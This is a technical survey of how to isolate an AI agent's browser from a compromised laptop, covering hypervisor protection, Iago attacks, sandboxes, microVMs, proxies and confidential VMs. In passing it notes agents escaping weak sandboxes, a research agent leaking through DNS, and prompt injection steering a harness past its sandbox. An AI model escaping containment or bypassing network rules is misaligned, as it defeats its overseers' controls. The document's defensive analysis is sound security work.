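A program also leaves data in the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. When the kernel interrupts a protected program, the hypervisor saves these values and clears the registers before the kernel can read them. For system calls, Chen and colleagues added a small piece of code to the program, called a shim, which copies only the necessary data into a buffer that the kernel may read. When one protected program writes to another through a pipe, the shim sends zeros through the kernel's pipe to keep the timing right and passes the real data through protected memory. A harness and a browser under the same protection could exchange commands this way without the kernel reading them.

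Overshadow ran unmodified Linux programs and added about 6,600 lines of code to the hypervisor, including encryption routines. Simple system calls took three to five times as long, but whole programs slowed much less. A web server on an ordinary network connection of the time lost less than 1% of its speed, and a database lost less than 30%. The researchers did not test a browser, which might slow more than the web server did because browsers make many system calls.

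The idea has lasted. In 2026, Chen and colleagues received a Most Influential Paper Award for this work. It also has limits that matter a good deal for an agent:

- The kernel can still see which parts of its memory a program uses and how long each operation takes. This sometimes reveals secrets such as encryption keys.
- The kernel still delivers input and draws the screen. Chen and colleagues did not try to protect either, although they considered it necessary for complete protection of web and e-mail programs.
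- The hypervisor joins the trusted computing base. In the researchers' own tests it ran on top of a Linux host, which could have interfered with it. A secure version would have to run directly on the hardware.
- The program may give away its own data. Chen and colleagues use the example of a program with a "DumpMyMemory" command, which a hostile kernel could trick it into running.

An open control port gives a browser something close to such a command, so the kernel would not need to decrypt the browser's memory. A hostile kernel can also fake a click, which the protected browser cannot distinguish from the traveller's.

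### Misleading a program with false answers

Even without the control port, a program has to trust much of the information it gets from the kernel. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) shows how much a hostile kernel can do when it cannot read or write the program's memory but can choose the numbers that system calls return.

Their basic attack abuses a request for memory:

1. The program asks the kernel for an unused block of memory, in which it will store incoming data.
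2. The kernel returns an address that is already in use. It lies in the program's stack, where the program records, among other things, which instruction to run after the current function ends.
3. The program writes the incoming data to that address and overwrites its own record.
4. When the function ends, the program continues wherever the new data sends it.

The program itself damages the protected memory, and the kernel never touches it. If the attacker chose the incoming data, they now control the program.

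Checkoway and Shacham extended this to any Linux program that uses malloc, the standard function for obtaining memory. They made an ordinary kernel hostile with a few hundred lines of code and used it to take over a four-line program. They also made a test server for encrypted connections reveal its private key. For convenience, they turned off the random placement of programs in memory, which normally makes such attacks harder. A hostile kernel could probably weaken this protection too, since the kernel starts every process.

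A second attack uses the process ID, the number the kernel uses to identify a running program. The Apache web server used several processes that began with the same random data, so each mixed in its process ID and the time to make its random numbers differ. If the kernel gave a second process the same ID and time as the first, both produced the same random number. An attacker could then replay a recorded connection, and the server would accept it again. If the recording contained a bank transfer, the bank might carry it out twice.

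This attack is hard to foresee because Apache did not use the process ID for its normal purpose. Ports and Garfinkel had already examined how different parts of a hostile operating system could undermine a protected program. They proposed having a trusted monitor verify the kernel's answers, arguing that checking an answer is easier than computing it. Checkoway and Shacham accept that this may be true but suspect the difference is smaller than it seems. For instance, to check the kernel's answers about memory, the monitor may have to account for everything the kernel does to manage it.

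Checkoway and Shacham stress that they did not break Overshadow itself, which might have handled some of these calls safely. They conclude that protection from a hostile kernel suits small programs written for the purpose better than large existing ones. Browsers are among the largest programs, and each of a browser's many libraries makes its own assumptions about the kernel.

### Virtualization-based security and enclaves

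Windows now uses a hypervisor to protect small pieces of software. With virtualization-based security, Hyper-V runs beneath Windows and divides it into virtual trust levels. The ordinary kernel, the browser and the game run at the lower level, while a separate Secure Kernel and a few protected programs run at the higher level. The ordinary kernel can edit its own page tables, but the hypervisor's tables deny it any access to the higher level's private memory, whereas Overshadow gave the kernel an encrypted copy.

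An early use of this technique was to protect login secrets. Windows 10 used it to isolate the service that handles users' credentials, according to ADMIN Magazine. Windows can also check kernel code signatures from the higher level, where the ordinary kernel cannot interfere. This keeps unsigned code out, but a flaw in a signed driver may still let an attacker change the ordinary kernel's data.

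Microsoft treats the separation between trust levels as a security boundary and intends to fix flaws in it. Its exception for administrators covers only the ordinary kernel, so a way for an administrator to break into the Secure Kernel should count as a vulnerability. In May 2026, Microsoft added a category for keys and credentials to its list of security features whose flaws it intends to fix. One of these features, VBS key protection, is meant to stop an attacker with administrator rights from exporting a protected key. As with the security chip, the attacker may still be able to use the key on the same computer.

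Other developers can use the higher trust level through enclaves, which are protected regions inside ordinary processes. Code outside an enclave, including the ordinary kernel, cannot read or change the enclave's data unless the enclave shares it. The Secure Kernel is an exception, so it belongs to the trusted computing base along with the hypervisor and the processor.

None of this automatically protects an ordinary browser, because the browser and its cookies stay at the lower level. Its developers would have to move selected secrets and code into an enclave, which would then face the same problem as the programs in the Iago attacks. Microsoft warns developers that an enclave "cannot trust anything that originates from the host process", the process that contains it.

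An enclave could, for example, hold the traveller's airline token. If it also encrypted the requests to the airline, the token would never appear in memory that the ordinary kernel can read. But the kernel controls the browser around the enclave and could instruct the enclave to send a cancellation. The enclave would need to enforce its own rule, such as allowing one change of date and nothing else. It would also need to verify that the traveller had approved the change, but her approval would reach it through a keyboard and screen that the compromised kernel controls.

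## Running the browser in a sandbox, container or virtual machine

Every process on a laptop depends on the same kernel, so developers try to limit how much of that kernel an agent's browser can reach. The four main kinds of boundary they use are operating-system sandboxes, containers, gVisor and microVMs. All four mainly protect the host from the browser and give the browser much less protection from the host.

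### One system call through four boundaries

Suppose a hostile page has exploited two bugs and runs its own code in the agent's browser process. The code tries to open a scan of the traveller's passport in her Documents folder, and opening a file requires a system call.

In an operating-system sandbox, the call goes straight to the host's kernel, which checks it against rules attached to the process. On macOS, these rules come from Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing system. On Linux, developers often combine two tools. Seccomp filters system calls by type, but it can't read the file name in a call, so it could block all attempts to open files but couldn't block only this file. Bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the file system, which may leave out the Documents folder. If the rules allow the call, the host's kernel opens the file.

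A container uses the same Linux features as bubblewrap, but gives the browser its own complete file system, process list and network settings. If the hostile code tries to open the passport file, the kernel searches only the container's files and won't find it unless someone has shared its folder with the container. The host's kernel still handles the request, so the hostile code can try to exploit any bug in that part of the kernel.

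gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. gVisor intercepts the system call and the Sentry answers it, using the files it has been given. The Sentry sometimes needs the host's kernel to fetch data, but it makes those requests itself and uses only a limited set of calls. An attacker who wants to exploit the host's kernel therefore usually has to take over the Sentry first.

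A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few emulated devices. When the browser tries to open a file, such as a passport file, the guest's kernel handles the call and searches the guest's virtual disk. If it needs data from that disk, it sends a request to a program on the host, such as Amazon's Firecracker, which reads the data from a disk image. The host's kernel receives only a request to read part of that image, not the request to open the passport file.

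### One memory access

The hostile code then tries to read the memory of the traveller's password manager, which runs on the host.

When a browser in a sandbox or container tries to read a memory address, the processor looks up the address in the browser's page tables, which have no entry leading to the password manager's memory. gVisor doesn't normally change this, because it intercepts system calls, not ordinary memory accesses. The host's kernel maintains the page tables for sandboxes, containers and gVisor, so a bug in that kernel can undo the separation.

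A virtual machine adds the second translation that Overshadow used. Modern processors do this in hardware with second-level page tables, which Intel calls extended page tables and AMD calls nested page tables. A memory access then works like this:

1. The browser reads from an address, A.
2. The guest's page tables translate A into G, an address in what the guest's kernel treats as physical memory.
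3. The second-level tables translate G into H, a location in the laptop's real memory.
4. If the second-level tables have no entry for G, the processor stops the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, which can supply memory, imitate a device or refuse.

An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can map a virtual address to any guest physical address. But only the hypervisor can change which host memory a guest physical address maps to, and it has created no mapping to the memory of the password manager running on the host.

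The second translation can be slow. On common 64-bit processors, an ordinary lookup goes through four levels of tables. In a virtual machine, the guest's tables are stored at guest addresses, so the processor has to translate the location of each one before reading it. The four guest tables and the final address need five translations, each taking four reads. Adding the four reads of the guest's own tables gives 5 × 4 + 4 = 24 memory reads in the worst case, instead of four. Processors keep recent translations in a cache, so most accesses avoid these extra reads.

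### Why the guest has no protection from the host

The hypervisor writes the second-level page tables and can give itself access to the guest's memory. On Linux, part of the hypervisor is in the host's kernel, and a program such as Firecracker supplies the virtual devices. That program's memory includes the guest's memory. If the traveller starts the virtual machine from her own account, the program runs as the same user as the malicious game, and the game can read the session token from the program's memory if the ptrace rules allow it.

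The disk image is an easier target because it is usually an ordinary file, which the game can copy and search for the browser's profile. If the guest runs Linux without a password wallet, the stored secrets have little protection. A traveller who moves her airline session from Chrome on Windows into such a guest may lose both App-Bound Encryption and DBSC, and leave the session in a file that any of her programs can read. A snapshot of a running virtual machine exposes even more, because it saves the browser's memory to disk, including decrypted tokens.

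Running the virtual machine under a separate account prevents a game on the host from accessing its disk image or the guest's memory. It doesn't protect against an administrator or a compromised host kernel.

### Measuring what each boundary exposes

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products for running AI-generated code on a single Linux server. They ran a trivial command and a heavier job that loaded Python data libraries, 100 times each, and recorded which system calls the isolating software made to the host's kernel. They also ran 28 checks for host details visible from inside the sandbox.

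| Product | Boundary | Kinds of host system call in the heavier job | Kinds of call its filter allows | Host details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 1 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 55 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 25 | No filter | 0 |
| gVisor | Kernel in an ordinary program | 41 | 84 | 2 |
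| Daytona | Container | 62 | No filter | 10 |

The container's result is worse than it needs to be because Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off the standard filter of Docker, the most widely used container software. Even with that filter, a container could use roughly 360 kinds of system call, compared with 84 for gVisor.

Firecracker's count was 13 in both jobs, while gVisor's rose from 33 to 41 and the container's from 57 to 62. None of the jobs involved a browser, which uses many more kernel features. A browser would probably widen the gap, because a microVM's guest kernel handles most of the extra work.

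The leaks also matter for privacy. Daytona's container revealed the serial numbers of the server's disks. If the traveller's agent ran in such a container on her laptop, an attacker who took over the browser could use the laptop's disk serial numbers to recognize it again, even after she had deleted the container.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested 14 kernel features and devices associated with known exploits. Code inside gVisor could reach five of them, compared with seven in E2B, 11 in microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in arrakis. This comparison is somewhat unfair to microVMs, because many of these features belong to the guest's kernel, and exploiting one would give the attacker control of only the guest. More worryingly, ordinary programs in an arrakis guest could reach the interface for starting further virtual machines, which exposes more of the hypervisor's code.

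A strong boundary also needs updates. The developers of the underlying software usually released fixes on the day they disclosed a flaw, but products adopted them anywhere from immediately to more than 471 days later. The self-hosted version of E2B had kept the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days. Such delays are hard to justify because agents have already escaped weak or misconfigured sandboxes, both in tests and in incidents in 2026.

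### Restricting an agent in place

OpenAI chose an operating-system sandbox for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, many programmers have customized their laptops for their work, and reproducing that setup in a container takes effort. Codex therefore runs commands directly on the programmer's machine and restricts what they can do. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, as OpenAI's developer instructions explain. The restrictions also apply to every process a command starts.

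OpenAI found that Windows had no equivalent tool, so it built one. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's later design creates separate local accounts for online and offline work. Codex runs commands under these accounts with reduced rights, and firewall rules control the accounts' network access.

By default, a Codex command can write in the project folder and read most files that the user can read, but it has no network access. OpenAI acknowledges that the command may be able to read secret keys elsewhere on the computer. This is a reasonable compromise for building software, since a command that reads a key can't upload it directly.

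The compromise fails for a browser, which needs network access. If the traveller turned on network access without changing the file-reading rule, a hijacked browser could upload her documents. A sandbox for a browser agent should restrict file reading from the start. This is easier than for a coding agent, because a browser needs little more than its own program files, its profile and perhaps one folder for the task.

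Claude Code has a similar sandbox, and Anthropic reports that it reduced permission requests by 84%. However, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. A persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command without those restrictions.

Claude Cowork's first version avoided this by running the harness inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the harness to the host because the whole product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed. Code that the agent runs stays in the virtual machine. Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact, which is plausible for an agent that mainly runs code. The impact would be greater for a browser agent, whose harness holds page text and sometimes passwords. On the host, the harness is exposed to the user's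 other programs. It also processes text from hostile pages, so a bug in it could give an attacker access to the laptop without having to escape the virtual machine.

### Chromium's own sandbox inside a container

Chromium's sandbox on Linux relies on user namespaces, a kernel feature that lets an ordinary program create a restricted environment for its own processes. Docker's standard filter normally stops programs in a container from creating user namespaces, so Chromium fails to start. A common solution is to start it with the "--no-sandbox" switch.

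The browser then works, and the container still separates it from the host. But an attacker who takes over the airline's renderer process no longer needs a second bug to get out of it, and can try to read the browser's profile, the mailbox's cookies and anything else that the same user can reach in the container. If the harness runs in the container too, its secret keys are also at risk. The container protects the traveller's documents on the laptop, but her logged-in accounts are less well protected than they would be in an ordinary desktop browser.

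A better solution is to change the container's filter so that Chromium can create its sandbox. This also carries a risk, because user namespaces expose more of the host's kernel and have contributed to several kernel exploits. User namespaces are among the 14 features in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test.

A microVM avoids this choice because the guest's kernel can offer user namespaces to Chromium without exposing that part of the host's kernel. An attacker who escapes the renderer process and takes over the guest's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. This is perhaps the best practical argument for using a microVM rather than a container for a browser that holds valuable logins.

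### Graphics

Browsers normally use the computer's graphics processor to draw pages. A container can use it only if the host shares the device, and the browser's graphics process then communicates directly with the host kernel's graphics driver. These drivers are large and complex, so sharing the device gives up some of the container's isolation.

A browser in a virtual machine can draw pages in three ways. A virtual graphics card can pass drawing commands to a program on the host, which must then handle commands from a possibly hostile guest. The host can instead give the guest a whole physical card, if it has a spare. The browser can also draw pages in software, which needs no graphics device.

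Tracekit Box, which Ghosh built on Firecracker, gives its guests no graphics processor, so the browser has to draw pages in software. This should be enough for an agent that reads text and presses buttons, but it uses more processor time and makes videos and 3D maps slow. Some websites may also treat the lack of a graphics card as a sign of automation.

### Shared folders and downloads

If the traveller shares a folder containing the airline's email with the guest, the folder's contents are no longer isolated. Claude Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete files. Read-only access is enough for the email. Anthropic also warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link in the shared folder may lead to the traveller's private documents, so the software has to follow the link before it checks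 whether the agent may open the file.

Downloads carry risk in the opposite direction, as they do between Windows sessions, because the traveller may open the file on her laptop. OpenAI describes a similar problem with Codex. An agent could alter software installed in the project folder, and the user's editor might later run it outside the sandbox.

KVM-Agent, by Nagashima, shares no folders with the host and quarantines files that leave the guest. Tracekit Box returns changes as a list of edits, and a program on the host accepts or rejects each file before writing anything. These checks suit source code, which a programmer can read. A PDF boarding pass is much harder to inspect, so opening it inside the guest is safer.

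### Saved profiles

A virtual machine is safest when it starts every task from a clean disk. The user then has to log in each time, so they may prefer to keep the browser's profile. But a saved profile also keeps anything an attacker has added to it, such as a malicious extension.

Nagashima points out that a stolen token keeps working after the traveller deletes the virtual machine. If she suspects an attack, she should delete the virtual machine and also log out of all sessions on the airline's and mailbox's websites from a device she trusts.

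*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM for coding agents on macOS. It can save installed programs and settings and load them into later sandboxes, a feature designed to reduce setup work. In an informal survey of 80 mostly technical people, 68 used coding agents, but 26 of those (38.2%) currently ran them in a sandbox. People who had tried sandboxes commonly complained about setup, networking and file sharing.

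SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests based on these complaints, while three other products passed 12 each. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests. The tests check whether a feature exists and don't measure how hard it is for an agent to escape.

Several of the features that earned SideKernel its score also connect the guest to the host. The clipboard carries text in both directions, and SideKernel forwards any port that opens in the guest to the laptop's loopback address. Prasakis notes that a malicious agent could use this forwarding to offer harmful services to the host. With a browser, forwarding would probably also expose the guest to programs on the host. If the harness opened a control port in the guest, the port would appear on the laptop, where the game could connect to it and request the cookies. The harness should control the browser through a pipe inside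 the guest instead, and forwarding should be off by default.

### Network rules outside the guest

Since an agent can turn off a firewall like KVM-Agent's from inside the guest, Tracekit Box enforces its network rules on the host. Every connection goes through a proxy there:

1. A program in the guest asks the proxy to connect to a named website.
2. A separate program on the host, which the guest cannot reach, decides whether the connection may go ahead. If the website is not on the approved list, a person also has to approve it, within two minutes.
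3. The proxy looks up the website's network address. It refuses addresses that belong to the host or to private networks.
4. It connects to the address it has just checked, so an attacker can't substitute another one in the meantime.
5. For an encrypted connection, it checks that the opening message names the same website.

The guest makes no DNS queries of its own, which blocks the route that OpenAI's research agent used in September 2026. For approved websites, the DNS lookup happens before the decision in step 2.

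All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed in 28.5 seconds, including the time to start the virtual machine. One check confirmed that the guest had no network card, and another that the proxy refused a request for an unapproved website. These were scripted checks of individual rules. Ghosh has not yet tested the system with a capable agent that tries to escape, and has not measured how much the proxy slows connections.

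Ghosh designed Tracekit Box for coding agents, and it would have trouble with a browser. Many web pages load material from dozens of addresses, but the proxy accepts at most 16 waiting approval requests and 30 new ones per minute. The proxy also has to read the website's name in the connection's opening message. Chromium-based browsers can encrypt this name, and the proxy refuses the connection when they do.

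Secrets are a bigger problem. Tracekit Box gives the guest a placeholder instead of a real key. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key in one part of the request, and only for approved websites. This works well for an API. But when a person logs in to the airline's website, the browser sends her password in a form, and the website returns a new session token for the browser to store. The token therefore ends up in the guest unless the proxy also manages cookies.

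A proxy that can read encrypted traffic can enforce finer rules, but it requires more trust. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a test environment that uses such a proxy. Google runs Chrome without a visible window in a gVisor sandbox and sends every connection to a local proxy. When the agent opens YouTube's usual address, the proxy supplies an imitation of the website. The proxy also creates a matching certificate on the spot, which Chrome accepts because Google has installed its own trust anchor in the sandbox.

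Google's environment is mainly meant for testing agents on thousands of simulated websites without harming real ones, and for starting each test from the same clean state. Google gives no measurements of the environment's security. A proxy like this could enforce CELLMATE's rules on the traveller's real airline session from outside the browser, but it would also have access to her password and session token, so it would have to be at least as well protected as the browser.

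Some rules are hard to enforce entirely from outside the virtual machine. When Anthropic fixed the flaw that had let an agent upload files to an attacker's account, it put the new check in a proxy inside the virtual machine, because the session's own requests can be identified only from there. This is sensible as long as the agent has limited rights inside the virtual machine, but an agent that took it over could probably bypass the check. A rule on the host would still be needed to limit where requests can go.

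As with Claude Cowork's proxy, a list of approved destinations doesn't control what the agent sends to them. If the traveller approved only the airline and the mailbox, a hijacked agent that could read her documents could still e-mail them to a stranger. OpenAI says that its own employees use Codex with such a list and that unfamiliar websites require approval.

### Earlier browsers in virtual machines

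Engineers put browsers in virtual machines long before agents used them. In 2006, researchers at the University of Washington described Tahoma, which ran each web application in a separate virtual machine and let the website's publisher limit which addresses the application could contact. Qubes OS, an operating system first released in 2012, lets people keep banking, work and casual browsing in separate virtual machines, and can open a suspicious file in one that it deletes afterwards. Microsoft's Application Guard opened websites that a company did not trust in an isolated copy of Edge. Microsoft has since retired Application Guard, but its plans for MXC include microVMs for higher-risk agents. Application Guard worked best for websites that required nothing from the user. An agent usually needs logged-in accounts, so its virtual machine contains something worth stealing. The designs of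 Tahoma and Qubes OS suggest using separate virtual machines for different sites, such as an airline and a bank.

### Moving the browser to another computer

A browser on a different computer shares no kernel with the traveller's laptop. The simplest option is a spare computer on her desk. Nagashima notes that this removes the route from guest to host, but it doesn't protect any passwords she enters there or limit what the agent does on the network.

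Companies can rent the other computer. In Windows 365 for Agents, the agent works in a Cloud PC, a Windows computer that Microsoft runs in a data centre and the customer manages. Microsoft claims that the effects of a compromise stay within a "disposable cloud instance". This is reasonable for the laptop's files and programs, but it can't be true of the traveller's accounts, because the agent can still cancel a flight from the Cloud PC.

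Hosted browser services, such as Browserbase, rent out only the browser. The customer's harness usually connects to the browser's control port over the internet and authenticates with an access key. These services commonly offer a viewer where a person can watch the page, log in or take over from the agent.

With either arrangement, the browser's memory and cookie files are no longer on the laptop, so the game can't copy the session token from there. But the traveller still controls the remote browser from the laptop, and an attacker can use the same connection:

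- A program with her ordinary rights may be able to copy the access key from the harness's files or memory. If the key has no further restrictions, the attacker can connect to the control port from anywhere, request all the cookies and operate the accounts.
- The same program may be able to capture the viewer's window, send clicks to it or copy the viewer's saved login. A viewer that shows a whole desktop also lets the attacker open the browser's developer tools and read the cookies there.
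- A compromised kernel can read or change anything that passes through the viewer, including the airline password, and can alter the task before it leaves the laptop.

The stolen access key partly undoes the benefit of DBSC. The airline may have tied the session to the remote computer, but the attacker is operating that computer's browser, so the session stays valid. Services can reduce the damage by issuing keys that work for a single session and expire quickly. Running the harness remotely too helps even more, because the laptop then never holds a key to the control port. The laptop would still hold the traveller's login to the service, but the service should offer fewer commands than the port does.

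The company that runs the remote computer also becomes part of the trusted computing base, because it controls the hypervisor and stores any profile that the browser keeps between tasks. An intruder who broke into the company's systems could gain the same access. The customer may not know how up to date the isolation software is. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could identify the Firecracker version that E2B supplied for customers' own servers, but not the one its cloud service used. Their study also left out attacks between customers on the same machine, which matter much more in a data centre than on a laptop.

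For someone who installs games from doubtful websites, a browser run by a professional operator may well be safer than one on their own computer. But the operator is a more attractive target because it holds many customers' sessions. Contracts and audits can discourage the operator from looking at those sessions, but an ordinary virtual machine can't stop it from doing so. Confidential VMs are meant to use hardware to prevent this.

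## Protecting the browser from its host with confidential computing

Confidential computing uses the processor to protect a browser's memory from the host's kernel and hypervisor. The browser runs in a trusted execution environment, and the processor can sign evidence of which software started there.

Some cryptographic methods offer similar secrecy without special hardware by computing on data that stays encrypted throughout. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, put the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them too slow for a conversation with a large language model. The methods would probably be too slow for a browser too. Trusted execution environments, by contrast, run ordinary programs at close to normal speed.

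### Enclaves and confidential VMs

An enclave protects part of a single process. Intel's SGX enforces this protection in the processor, without the hypervisor and Secure Kernel that Windows enclaves rely on. This keeps the trusted computing base small, but developers would still have to split the browser into protected and unprotected parts, and the protected part would remain vulnerable to Iago attacks.

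A confidential VM protects a whole guest, including its kernel. An unmodified browser can run in it, and the guest kernel handles the browser's system calls from inside the protected memory. But the trusted computing base grows to include that kernel and any other privileged software in the guest.

The three main designs divide the work differently:

| Design | What keeps the hypervisor out | Where the memory key comes from | What produces the signed evidence |
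|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Memory encryption, and a hardware table of which guest owns each page of memory | A security coprocessor in the AMD chip makes one for each guest | The coprocessor, with a signing key unique to the chip |
| Intel TDX | Memory encryption, and the TDX Module, Intel firmware that stands between hypervisor and guest | The processor makes a temporary one for each guest | The TDX Module, with certificates that lead back to Intel |
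| Arm CCA | Hardware access checks, and a small firmware component called the Realm Management Monitor | The hardware holds it | The Realm Management Monitor |

In each case the memory keys stay in the hardware. Neither the user nor the cloud company holds a copy.

AMD developed its design in stages that offer different protections, so a company that advertises only "AMD SEV" leaves it unclear which protections it uses. Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026), one of whom works at AMD, describe the versions in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*. Basic SEV encrypts the guest's memory. SEV-ES also encrypts the processor's registers whenever the guest pauses, so the hypervisor cannot read the values the guest was working on. SEV-SNP adds protection against tampering. Without it, a hypervisor that cannot read a page of memory may still be able to replace it with an older encrypted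 copy, and the guest would carry on with out-of-date data.

Under all three designs, the hypervisor still decides when the guest runs and how much memory it gets, and it usually supplies the virtual disk and network card. These devices normally cannot read the guest's private memory, so the guest copies outgoing data into a shared area that the host can read.

Web traffic is already encrypted when it reaches that area, but files are not, so an unencrypted virtual disk is as exposed as that of an ordinary virtual machine. Even if the disk is encrypted, the host can restore an old version of it, perhaps one containing a malicious extension that the user has since deleted. Abdollahi and colleagues treat this rollback as a separate problem from memory protection, and tried out ShieldFS, a file system that detects it.

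### Checking the environment before releasing a token

TDX and SEV-SNP are features of server processors, so the traveller would probably rent her confidential VM. Suppose she wants to give the browser in it her airline session token, and the airline has not bound the session to her laptop through DBSC. Attestation lets her check the remote environment first:

1. A program on her laptop picks a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the guest.
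2. Software in the guest creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It passes the nonce and a fingerprint of the public key to the trusted hardware or firmware.
3. The hardware or firmware adds a measurement, which is a hash of what the host loaded into the guest at the start, such as the kernel and its start-up options. Under Arm CCA, the guest can add hashes of software it loads later.
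4. It signs the result.
5. The program on the laptop follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and checks that the nonce is the one it sent, so nobody can reuse an old report. It also checks that the firmware has no known flaws and that the measurement matches software she accepts.
6. If everything matches, the program encrypts the token with the guest's public key and sends it. If anything fails, the token stays on the laptop.

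If the airline does use DBSC, she has to log in through the remote browser instead, and she should run the same checks before typing her password.

The traveller cannot tell from a hash alone whether the software is acceptable, so someone has to publish the hashes of acceptable versions, preferably with source code that others can build to get the same hashes. Companies can use a key broker to check the evidence and release secrets. NVIDIA describes one called Trustee, which releases a key, credential or token to a guest once attestation succeeds and by default refuses clients without valid evidence. The broker holds the token until then, so it must also run on a trustworthy computer.

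The public key in step 2 prevents an attack in which someone who controls a gateway in front of the confidential VM forwards the nonce to the genuine guest and returns its genuine report. If the traveller's program then sends the token over its ordinary connection, the attacker can copy it before passing it on. The agent still changes the flight, so the traveller has no reason to suspect anything. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call this an endpoint-substitution relay. It is possible because TLS, the encryption that websites use, identifies the service while attestation identifies the environment, and the two checks may refer to different computers.

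Tying the report to a key helps only if the key is hard to steal. Many systems use one key for months, and an attacker who copies it can impersonate the protected environment for as long as the evidence for that key is accepted. Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, which ties the report to the temporary key of the current TLS connection and holds back the client's traffic until the check succeeds. It needs no changes to the application. On a server with Hygon CSV, another confidential VM technology, it handled small requests in 56.9–65.5% less time than an existing method that adds a second layer of encryption.

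TLSLatch still fails if an attacker has the service's credentials, has a protected machine that the client accepts, and can read the data that arrives there. Accepting any genuine chip is therefore a weak policy.

Attestation also does not protect the computer that performs the check. If the game controls the laptop's kernel, it can copy the token before step 6 or change the verdict. The traveller would have to use a clean device to check the remote browser and log in to it.

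### Popcorn's hardware and what it measures

Reclaim Protocol, a company whose software lets people prove facts from their online accounts, has released Popcorn, a browser service that applies these ideas to agents. *Launching Popcorn* promises "a browser that nobody can look inside", not even the cloud provider or the company itself. Anyone can run the open-source version. On the hosted service, an agent pays $0.01 for five minutes with a browser and, if it gets stuck, can hand the browser to a person.

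The choice of hardware weakens that promise. Reshamwala (2026) writes in *Why We Built Popcorn* that the company first used SEV-SNP on Amazon's cloud, but too few nearby regions offered it. The company then moved to Google, which offered "AMD SEV-backed" machines in more places. Popcorn's browsers now run on Confidential GKE Nodes, confidential VMs that Google's container service manages. Google Cloud lists these nodes under AMD SEV in its table of attestation support.

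This suggests that Popcorn gave up SEV-SNP's protection against tampering to be closer to its users. This is uncertain because "SEV" can also mean the whole family, and Google's *Remote Attestation and Sealing on Confidential GKE nodes (vTPM, SEV-SNP, TDX)* shows that such nodes can also use the newer technologies. Reclaim Protocol's *TEE Check* states that the cloud provider and host operating system can neither read nor modify a browser session, but the claim about modification would be too strong if the session ran on basic SEV.

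*TEE Check* describes the evidence as a statement signed by the processor itself. For SEV, however, Google's attestation service relies on a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip that Google provides, so the user must trust Google as well as AMD's hardware. The same Reclaim page does say that users must trust AMD's chips and Google's Confidential VM platform, which is more accurate than the launch promise. A customer who wants protection from Google should insist on SEV-SNP or TDX, with evidence taken directly from the hardware.

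As for the software, each browser has a small attestation service beside it. In reply to a nonce, this service returns fingerprints of the browser's image and its own image, along with Google's attestation. An image here is the packaged software from which a container starts. Reclaim Protocol's *Popcorn* tells customers to make their own decision before sharing sensitive data, and lists what to verify:

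- the nonce, the time and the version of the proof;
- the signature on Google's token, who signed it, for whom, and what it claims about the hardware;
- whether the evidence belongs to this particular browser;
- whether both images are on the customer's approved list.

These checks do not cover everything that can reach the browser's memory. Each node runs many customers' browsers in separate pods, which are small groups of containers. Pods on one node normally share its kernel, so a hostile page that takes over the kernel could read other customers' sessions. The hardware keeps the host out of the node but does not isolate the pods from each other. Kubernetes, the software that manages the pods, also normally lets an administrator run commands inside a running container. Reshamwala does not explain how Popcorn prevents this, and matching image fingerprints would not reveal such commands.

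Approving the images takes continual work. *TEE Check* lists five versions of one of Reclaim's other components between 24 August and 21 October 2026. Customers who automatically accept each hash the company publishes can detect an unpublished change, but they still depend on someone else to read the published code.

### Popcorn's encrypted connections and live view

When Popcorn's browser visits an airline's website, the encrypted web connection should end in the browser, inside the protected memory. Google can see from its network which servers the browser contacts and how much data passes, but not the session token. Reclaim's identity proofs are more complicated, because a second protected component takes part in encryption and decryption.

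The user's connection to the browser needs separate protection. The harness receives a web address for the browser's control port, and a person receives another for its live view. Reclaim Protocol tells customers to treat both addresses as temporary secrets. Anyone who has the control port's address can get the browser's cookies, even when the browser runs in confidential memory.

For the live view, Reclaim replaced a video stream with VNC, an older remote-desktop system that sends only the parts of the screen that have changed. Reshamwala reports that this worked better on slow mobile networks. The images travel over an encrypted connection through a regional gateway, but he does not specify whether the encryption ends at the gateway or inside the browser's node.

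If the connection ends at the gateway, whoever controls that machine can watch the screen and record the traveller's airline password when she takes over to type it. The password would be exposed on its way to the browser, even though her cookies would be safe in the browser's memory. Until the company documents this connection, customers should count the gateway as part of the trusted computing base. They should also count the laptop or phone that displays the page.

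The usage figures for Popcorn come from Reclaim, with no independent measurements. Popcorn created 102,859 sessions in the 30 days to 5 August 2026, with an average length of about six minutes. The median request for a browser took 470 milliseconds, because the service keeps browsers running in advance. A smaller software image cut the start-up time for a new browser from about 15 seconds to two. Most of these sessions probably came from people proving things about their accounts, Reclaim's main business, rather than from agents. The figures show that a confidential VM can run a real browser for many users. Reclaim gives no comparison with the same browser on ordinary servers, so the overhead of the protection can't be worked out from these figures.

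### AgenTEE: separate protection for agent and model

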